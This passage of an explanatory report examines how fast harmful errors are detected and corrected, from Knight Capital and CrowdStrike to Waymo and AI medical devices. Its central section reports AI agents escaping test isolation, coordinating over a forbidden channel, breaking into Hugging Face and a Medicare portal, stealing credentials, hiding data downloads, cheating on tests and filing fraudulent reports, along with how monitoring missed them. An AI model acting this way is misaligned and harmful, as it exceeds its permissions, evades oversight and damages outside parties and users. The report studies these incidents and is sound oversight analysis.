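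In general, if an error harms *R* people in the first hour, and each hour harms *g* times as many as the hour before, the total after *T* hours is

*H* = *R*(*g*^*T* − 1) / (*g* − 1),

and doubling *T* multiplies *H* by *g*^*T* + 1. In the example, half of the 40,950 people come to harm in the twelfth hour, so stopping the error one hour earlier would spare half of them. Such growth can't continue for long, because the error eventually runs out of people or machines to affect. A company that responds within a day may find that it has already done so.

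### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Steady harm can also outrun people if the rate is high enough. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, incorrectly installed new code in the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The mistake set off an old, defective function that nobody was meant to use any more. The program then no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

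When the market opened on 1 August, the program sent out more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes to fill 212 customer orders, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC also reported that Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

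Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff could see that something was badly wrong but not why. In one attempt to fix it, according to the SEC, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

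An automatic limit would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, so a rule that halted the program at $500 million would have stopped it in less than four minutes. The SEC already required brokers to have controls on the orders they sent, and Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that its controls were inadequate.

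### Seventy-eight minutes at CrowdStrike

The security update that disabled millions of computers in 2024 came from CrowdStrike, whose software watches for attacks on its customers' machines. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July to gather data on possible new methods of attack. The update made Windows crash, and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that this was long enough to crash more than eight million devices. Microsoft's estimate was 8.5 million, an average of about 109,000 a minute over those 78 minutes.

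CrowdStrike recognised the error and withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but repairing the damage took much longer. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update. Many of those that had kept crashing and restarting, and people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines running its software was back to about 99% of its previous level. A single fix can correct every copy of a chatbot, but CrowdStrike could not repair every computer this way because the error had disabled the machines that needed the fix.

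A staged release would have done more good than a faster response. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March and on an automatic checker, which had a bug of its own, as Digital Watch's *CrowdStrike blames quality control bug for faulty update* notes. If the company had sent the update to a random 1% of machines first and taken the same 78 minutes to react, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Anthropic's canary groups missed faults that made answers slightly worse, but CrowdStrike wouldn't have needed to wait long to spot its fault, because a computer that crashes drops out of contact at once.

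Security companies have a reason to hurry, since a delay can leave customers exposed to a new attack. But an update that only gathered information could probably have waited an hour. CrowdStrike has since added more stages to its release process, with checks that an update must pass, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

### AI agents in other people's systems

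Staff at both companies knew within the hour that something was wrong. An AI agent can work unwatched for much longer. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that their agents had reached outside systems without permission. The table gives the main dates, with "by" marking those where the developer may have known earlier.

| Incident | Date of the act | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Disclosure | Act to disclosure |
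|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told 20 July, public 21 July | 10 days from the start |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | Government agency told 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agent spends from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | 26 June | OpenAI | September | Public told by 16 October | Up to 112 days |
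| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | Unclear | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's incident | May | Unclear | By about 19 September | Confirmed about 19 September | About 4 months |

The Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents happened during testing or training, as did most of the others that OpenAI has disclosed. These agents weren't public products, so there were no customers to complain, the kind of warning that exposed the faults in Claude Code. The incidents are therefore evidence of how well developers monitor their own systems, but they are little evidence of what a large number of users would reveal.

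OpenAI argues that its public products are better protected. Its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes preliminary experiments in which agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. The main model in the attack was also a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. Neither point lessens the harm to Hugging Face, though both are relevant to the risk from ChatGPT.

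### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion while it was under way. According to the company's timeline, as summarised by the blogger Dubach, the agents entered its main systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

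OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to investigate. On 20 July they found login credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled because an attacker had taken them. This led the two companies to realise they were probably investigating the same incident.

By then the attack had been over for a week. In less than 13 hours, the agents had gone from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets it hosts, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

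The attack also shows how quickly unattended agents can multiply a problem. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examined the agents' records with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces how the attack grew. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a channel that others could use to send messages. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 were taking part in the attack, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had used the channel.

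The number of agents grew fifty-fold within hours, then about fourteen-fold over nearly three days. Some of the later rise came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July. The number of agents also doesn't measure harm, since many of them spent their time trying to cheat on their own tests. Still, anyone who had shut the channel down on the first evening would have had a few dozen agents to deal with.

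OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI to analyse much of the material, because more than a thousand of the records were extremely long. METR's remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident. METR can therefore confirm what the agents did, but OpenAI supplied the dates on which its staff knew about it.

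### Warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified several occasions when OpenAI missed a warning or failed to act on one.

Around 26 May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

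OpenAI had signals, and responders knew on 27 June which test was responsible. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for such incidents did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, so the delay in detection continued. Staff who run hacking tests expect to see hacking, much as doctors in the 1980s expected some of their heart patients to die.

Even when OpenAI did react, the agents were faster. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, which is a respectable response time by human standards for a Sunday. Most of what the agents did inside OpenAI that day happened in those five and a half hours. At 14:43 they stole internal credentials, which they used to read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys. They had full control of one of the underlying machines by 15:59, and at 16:48 one agent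 created a new administrator account.

### Finding old incidents in the logs

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to search its records for earlier cases. It found one in Australia, where an agent had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, places this break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, local time (18 June in the United States). The agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

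OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs, so detection took up to 55 days. OpenAI waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email.

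The break-in was over in about an hour, so finding it sooner would not have prevented it. The later delay could have mattered more, because for four weeks OpenAI knew of a way into a government system and the system's owner apparently did not. Anyone else who found it during that time could have used it.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. That is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few days, but not a month. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports that Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, nine days before the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response had not been good enough.

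Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported four more incidents from June, two of which OpenAI rated critical. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, OpenAI discovered three of the four only in August or September. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents, mostly from May and June, which the company had identified or published months later.

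In one of the critical cases, an agent downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data from an organisation's internal system and did not tell its testers. In the other, an agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first refused it access. The AI model grading the agent's answers in that test did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI had assigned to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about them. These cases add to the evidence that one AI model is an unreliable check on another.

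The searches partly support the optimists. OpenAI could search billions of runs and find an hour of misbehaviour from two months earlier because its systems had recorded it. But the records were of no use until somebody looked, and the company began looking mainly because Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents.

Even a complete record may not identify the people affected. Agents in OpenAI's research systems took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside websites, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. OpenAI had removed the link between the images and users' accounts to protect their privacy, so it couldn't tell the users concerned, and the correction lag for them may never end. It asked the websites to take the images down, but some stayed online for a while.

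### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests, and by 25 July it had halted all work on the research model behind most of the attack. It had missed one copy of a related model, which it found and shut down on 29 July. It also cut the research systems' internet access and promised tools that can halt a whole class of tests at once. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for staff to report safety problems, which the company announced on 16 September. Anthropic also paused some of its training, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. Both companies told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such break-ins, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

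The most relevant change is to monitoring. OpenAI already used AI to read the reasoning some of its agents write down as they work, and is extending this to training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also developing a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

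OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The rule to pause in uncertain cases addresses that failure better than the extra alerts do.

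A pause one hour after detection would have been soon enough on 19 July, when the agents stole the credentials more than two and a half hours after the alert. It would also have come well within the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face, but it would have been too late for Knight Capital, whose losses were complete after 45 minutes.

False alarms could weaken the arrangement. Suppose OpenAI monitors a million runs a day and its system wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, which would take 50 hours to check at half an hour each. If a real emergency came once a month, staff would dismiss about 3,000 false alarms for each real one, and might stop acting on alarms, as Knight's staff failed to act on the 97 emails. OpenAI could let the system pause runs automatically, as a trading limit does. It would then lose some legitimate work with each false alarm, which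 is easier to accept in a test than in a product customers rely on.

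## From finding an error to removing it

Pausing a system stops the harm, but the error is still there when the system restarts. How long the error takes to remove depends mainly on whether anyone understands its cause and on who controls the copies people are using.

### How fast each remedy works

AI companies can correct a system in several ways. The table shows roughly how long each takes, from the decision to act until the remedy is in place, with physical recalls for comparison.

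| Remedy | How it works | Rough time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting use | The company switches off a feature or limits where the system operates | Minutes to hours | The fault remains, and users lose part of the service |
| Changed instructions | The company rewrites the standing text a model receives before each conversation | Hours | The model may not follow the new text reliably |
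| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the faulty one | About a day | It helps only if the earlier version lacked the fault |
| Retraining | Further training changes the model itself | Weeks to months | It can change answers on other subjects |
| Software recall | The maker sends an update to cars or devices | Days to weeks | The update may miss some causes of the problem |
| Physical recall | Owners bring in the product or throw it away | Months to years | Many owners never respond |

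OpenAI used two of these remedies against GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, first changed instructions and then a rollback.

A company can restrict a system's use before anyone understands the fault. In 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had problems on freeways, including some around construction zones. According to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, Waymo limited freeway driving until it could find the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways on 25 June. A month earlier, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) had described cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping. Waymo had already changed how it operated every affected car as an interim remedy.

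### Copies that nobody can recall

All the fast remedies require control over the running system. A company that hosts its own chatbot has that control and can correct the chatbot in every country at once, whereas a drug withdrawn in one country often stayed on sale in others. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run the model on their own computer without any connection to the developer.

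If the developer finds a fault, it can take down the original files and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete or change the copies people already have, and it usually doesn't know who has them. Some users will have adapted the model and would have to repeat that work on the corrected version.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little a takedown can achieve. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train the model contained images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that websites stop distributing, where feasible, versions of the model without added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had copies and could upload them again.

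If users replace a tenth of the remaining faulty copies each month, 28% will still be in use after a year, and the fault may never be fully removed. The developer also receives no telemetry from these copies, so it may be slow to learn of the fault.

Downloading a model has benefits too. A hospital that runs its own copy is safe from the kind of bad overnight update that degraded Claude Code. Outside researchers can examine the weights, and users can repair a fault without waiting for the developer, though each user has to decide to do so.

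Open weights are an extreme case of a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought its worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

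Hosted AI seems to escape this dilemma only in part. A rollback takes about as much technical work in the fifth year as in the first, but users come to depend on a system's behaviour. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the old model for paying users within days. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. By that standard, a hosted model is a better choice than a downloaded one, provided the company hosting it is willing to correct it.

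### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update all of them, so its cars are a good test of the claim that one fix repairs every copy. In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on while children could still have been crossing.

The Austin school district had unusually good evidence of this. It put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and they catch more than 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district released videos of 19 violations by Waymo between 19 August and 14 November. Schools in Atlanta also recorded violations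 by Waymo.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been designed to get out of the way of certain vehicles, including school buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

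Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most cars had received the release. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next scheduled release. The update went out in stages from 5 to 17 November and made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a bus with its signals on over getting out of the way.

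Waymo therefore finished repairing its fleet 56 days after the first known case and 18 days after the decision. No owner had to bring a car to a garage. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles came on 10 December, more than three weeks after Waymo finished the work.

Outsiders had also been pressing Waymo. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October because of media reports. The regulator's later *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the reported incident, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), sent on 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo about a software fix and a possible recall. Waymo doesn't say in its filing how far this attention influenced its decisions.

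### Why violations continued

On 20 November the school district's lawyer complained that five violations had happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the update. The last of the 19 violations the district had documented by then was on 14 November, when Waymo was still updating its cars, so the five were weaker evidence of a failed fix than they seemed.

Later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars, and School Transportation News reported two or three more violations after that. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, and the Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by early March.

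By these counts, violations in Austin fell from about 1.5 a week before mid-November to about 0.4 a week over the next three and a half months. School holidays account for part of the drop, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period. The update probably helped, but violations continued.

One reason is that the cars were passing buses because of more than one problem. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it described, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 had some other cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

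NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later case involving an empty Waymo car in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars driven by people also passed the bus.

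The November update could not have prevented this, because the software did stop and a person then gave it the wrong answer. An update can reach every car without ending a harm that has several causes. Google had a similar problem when it removed two misleading summaries about liver tests, but slightly reworded searches still produced them.

The Texas Tribune quotes Travis Pickford of the school district's police as saying that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, while "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo. Thousands of cars running the same software look like one driver who keeps reoffending, while the 7,000 human violations a year come from many different drivers, and only the driver who gets a ticket learns from it. Still, Waymo could tell from each ticket that the problem persisted. The district had asked it to keep its cars off the road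 from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, which did not require understanding the problem, but Waymo refused.

The official investigations are still open in December 2026. NHTSA announced on 9 November that it was examining 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the 2025 update had worked, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. But 19 of Austin's 25 tickets came before that date, so NHTSA must be counting a different set of incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

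According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, NHTSA closed its 2025 evaluation when it opened the new query, and the NTSB is still investigating. Waymo may well have solved the problem with later updates, but almost a year passed between the end of the November update and NHTSA's formal query about whether it had worked.

### Early recalls of medical devices

Makers of medical devices that contain AI also issue recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined devices the FDA had cleared for sale. MedTech Dive reports that the study covered 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. About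 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted devices instead of recalls and found something similar. Makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, and the median time from authorisation to recall was 1.2 years (interquartile range 0.7 to 2.9 years).

These times are much shorter than the 18 years that the median withdrawn drug spent on the market, but a device recall is often only a correction or a warning, and the device stays in use. Changes to a drug's label would be a fairer comparison, but the withdrawal studies left them out. Many AI devices are also recent, which raises the share of recalls that come early, as it does with recent drugs. A device authorised in 2024 could have had only early recalls by the time Lee and colleagues published.

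An early recall can mean that the maker was watching closely, or that it sold a device with faults it should have found beforehand. Suppose two makers each design a device with ten faults, eight of them easy to find. The first maker tests its device on patients before selling it, removes the eight, and recalls it twice in the fourth year for the other two. The second skips the tests and recalls its device eight times in the first year and twice in the fourth. 80% of the second maker's recalls came early, and none of the first maker's did. The careless maker would seem better at finding errors if we judged the two only by how early their recalls came.

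In their other main result, Lee and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation, which means testing on patients or their data, were more likely to be recalled. This supports the less flattering explanation. Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that missing information about clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

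American rules allow this gap. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes this route as requiring only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. That older device may have had little testing too.

The association between untested devices and recalls doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Untested devices may differ in other ways, such as what they are for or how many hospitals use them, and people have more chances to find faults in a widely used device. It would help to know how long each fault was active and how many patients it affected. A recall in a device's first month doesn't show how long the fault was active, because an update may have introduced it only a week earlier.

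### A known error that persists

Some errors persist long after they are widely known. In 2023 two New York lawyers in Mata v. Avianca submitted a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. In June the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and newspapers around the world covered the story.

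Lawyers and people representing themselves have kept making the same mistake. In one case before the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with material invented by AI. It held about 500 cases by early November 2025, and Charlotin said new ones had risen from about two a week to two or three a day. The count passed 1,000 in 2026.

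The database contains only cases that a judge or an opponent noticed, and more lawyers now use AI, so it doesn't measure how often AI invents citations. If models made half as many mistakes but four times as many people relied on them, the number of cases would still double. The count does show that public knowledge of an error was not enough to stop the harm.

A language model writes text that resembles its training data, and it can easily imitate the regular form of a citation without a real case behind it, so there was no faulty update to reverse. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests make this worse because a guess might earn a mark and "I don't know" never does. Connecting the model to a database of real cases helps, but in 2024 Stanford researchers found that commercial legal tools built this way still gave false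 information in about a sixth to a third of their answers.

The reliable fix is for lawyers to look up every case before they cite it. This takes minutes, but no AI company can quickly get lawyers to make it a habit.

### Reports from outside the company

Most of the corrections described so far began with someone outside the company who had good evidence, such as the school district with its cameras. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues from AI, law and computer security want to make such reports easier to send and harder to ignore. Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, argues that in-house teams cannot cover everything when about a billion people use AI systems in dozens of languages. Outsiders include doctors, lawyers and speakers of languages that nobody on the testing team knows.

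Longpre said that people who find a flaw now tend to email a single company, post about it on social media, or keep quiet because it isn't clear whom to tell. He and his colleagues propose a standard form for giving engineers what they need to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. A shared system would then send the report to every company affected, including those that build products on someone else's model. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test systems in good faith, and payment for useful findings.

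Computer security already works largely this way. Longpre noted that Google alone had paid researchers $12 million in the previous year for finding weaknesses in its software. For most other AI flaws, he said, researchers had no comparable legal protection and little reward, though OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer some bounties.

The standard form would supply the reproducible examples that Anthropic's engineers often lacked, and sharing reports would help with correlated errors. The proposal would help less with errors that nobody recognises. It could also overwhelm staff with weak reports, and a company could still read a good report and do nothing.

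### What developers must report

Laws can require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. The table shows the main rules in the European Union and the United States as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
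| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, with possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | Applies since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
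| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving these models: 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations.

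Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once it applies, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. That is a sensible precaution for software that its maker can overwrite in a day, though it may sometimes conflict with fixing a fault at once.

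California's definition is much narrower than the EU's. A critical safety incident is tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

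The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage. Whether California would require such an incident to be reported would therefore depend mostly on the clause about deception, which is open to interpretation. The state also lets members of the public report incidents and protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

Almost all everyday errors fall outside these definitions. The tenant who loses a deposit has suffered neither an injury nor serious damage to property. Flattery that makes people less willing to repair a friendship does not legally count as an incident, and neither does a gradual loss of skill. An invented citation may lose a client the case without triggering a report. A wrong range for a liver test could lead to a death. The EU's wording covers deaths that AI causes indirectly, but this one would be reported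 only if the system falls under the Act's reporting rules and somebody connects the death with the search. In California, small losses spread across a million users don't add up to a single incident, even if the total is enormous.

The deadlines also don't start until the developer learns of an incident or establishes that it happened. A 15-day rule that covered the Medicare break-in would have roughly halved the 29 days OpenAI took to tell the Australian agency, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the break-in sooner.
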